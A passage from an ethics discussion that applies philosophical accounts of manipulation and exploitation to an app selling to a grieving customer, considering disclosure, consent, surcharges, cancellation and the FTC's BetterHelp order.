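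These verdicts are interpretations, and a follower of Goodin or Wood might dispute some of them. A "yes" under Wood's account doesn't by itself mean the sale was wrong, and the last column uses the looser standard for manipulation that Susser and colleagues allow.

Disclosure would change the verdict only of those who object to the secrecy. If the app said "You searched for pet cremation, so you might like this", the operator would still be selling to someone it knows is grieving. The message would also be so tactless that many people would close the app. If sales collapse once customers know the reason for a recommendation, the operator has learned that those sales depended on secrecy.

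Opting in does more to justify the offers than disclosure alone, because the man has invited them, but the choice has to be real. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against BetterHelp sets a demanding standard. The company must explain, separately from its privacy policy, what information it will use, for what purpose and who will receive it, and must give people an easy way to withdraw. Consent obtained through an interface that impairs their choice doesn't count. The order also bans the company from giving customers' treatment information to outside companies for advertising, even if the customers agree.

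With a surcharge, every verdict becomes "yes". Wertheimer objects because the man pays £5 more than the fair price, and the duty of loyalty now applies because the operator has used his searches against his interests. The size of a fair price matters too. If the app sold him a £900 sofa at the price everybody pays, Wertheimer would still not object, but Goodin's objection would be much more serious. The duty of loyalty could also apply if the operator had reason to think he would regret buying the sofa. Similarly, therapy at $90 a week may be fairly priced and still ruin somebody's budget.

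Easy cancellation helps most when sadness impaired the decision. If a customer who was low on Friday keeps his order after a night's sleep, his mood is a less convincing explanation for the sale. But easy cancellation does little for someone who is still low in the morning, and it doesn't address secrecy. A customer who cancels a therapy subscription also can't make Facebook erase its record that she asked for one.

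Suppose the app infers the man's grief and sends him a free tin without explaining why, and the operator makes no profit from it. On any account that requires the exploiter to gain, this is not exploitation. Susser and colleagues could still object if the gift were meant to influence him. He might well prefer the free tin to an honest offer at £9, and still want to know how the app found out about his dog.
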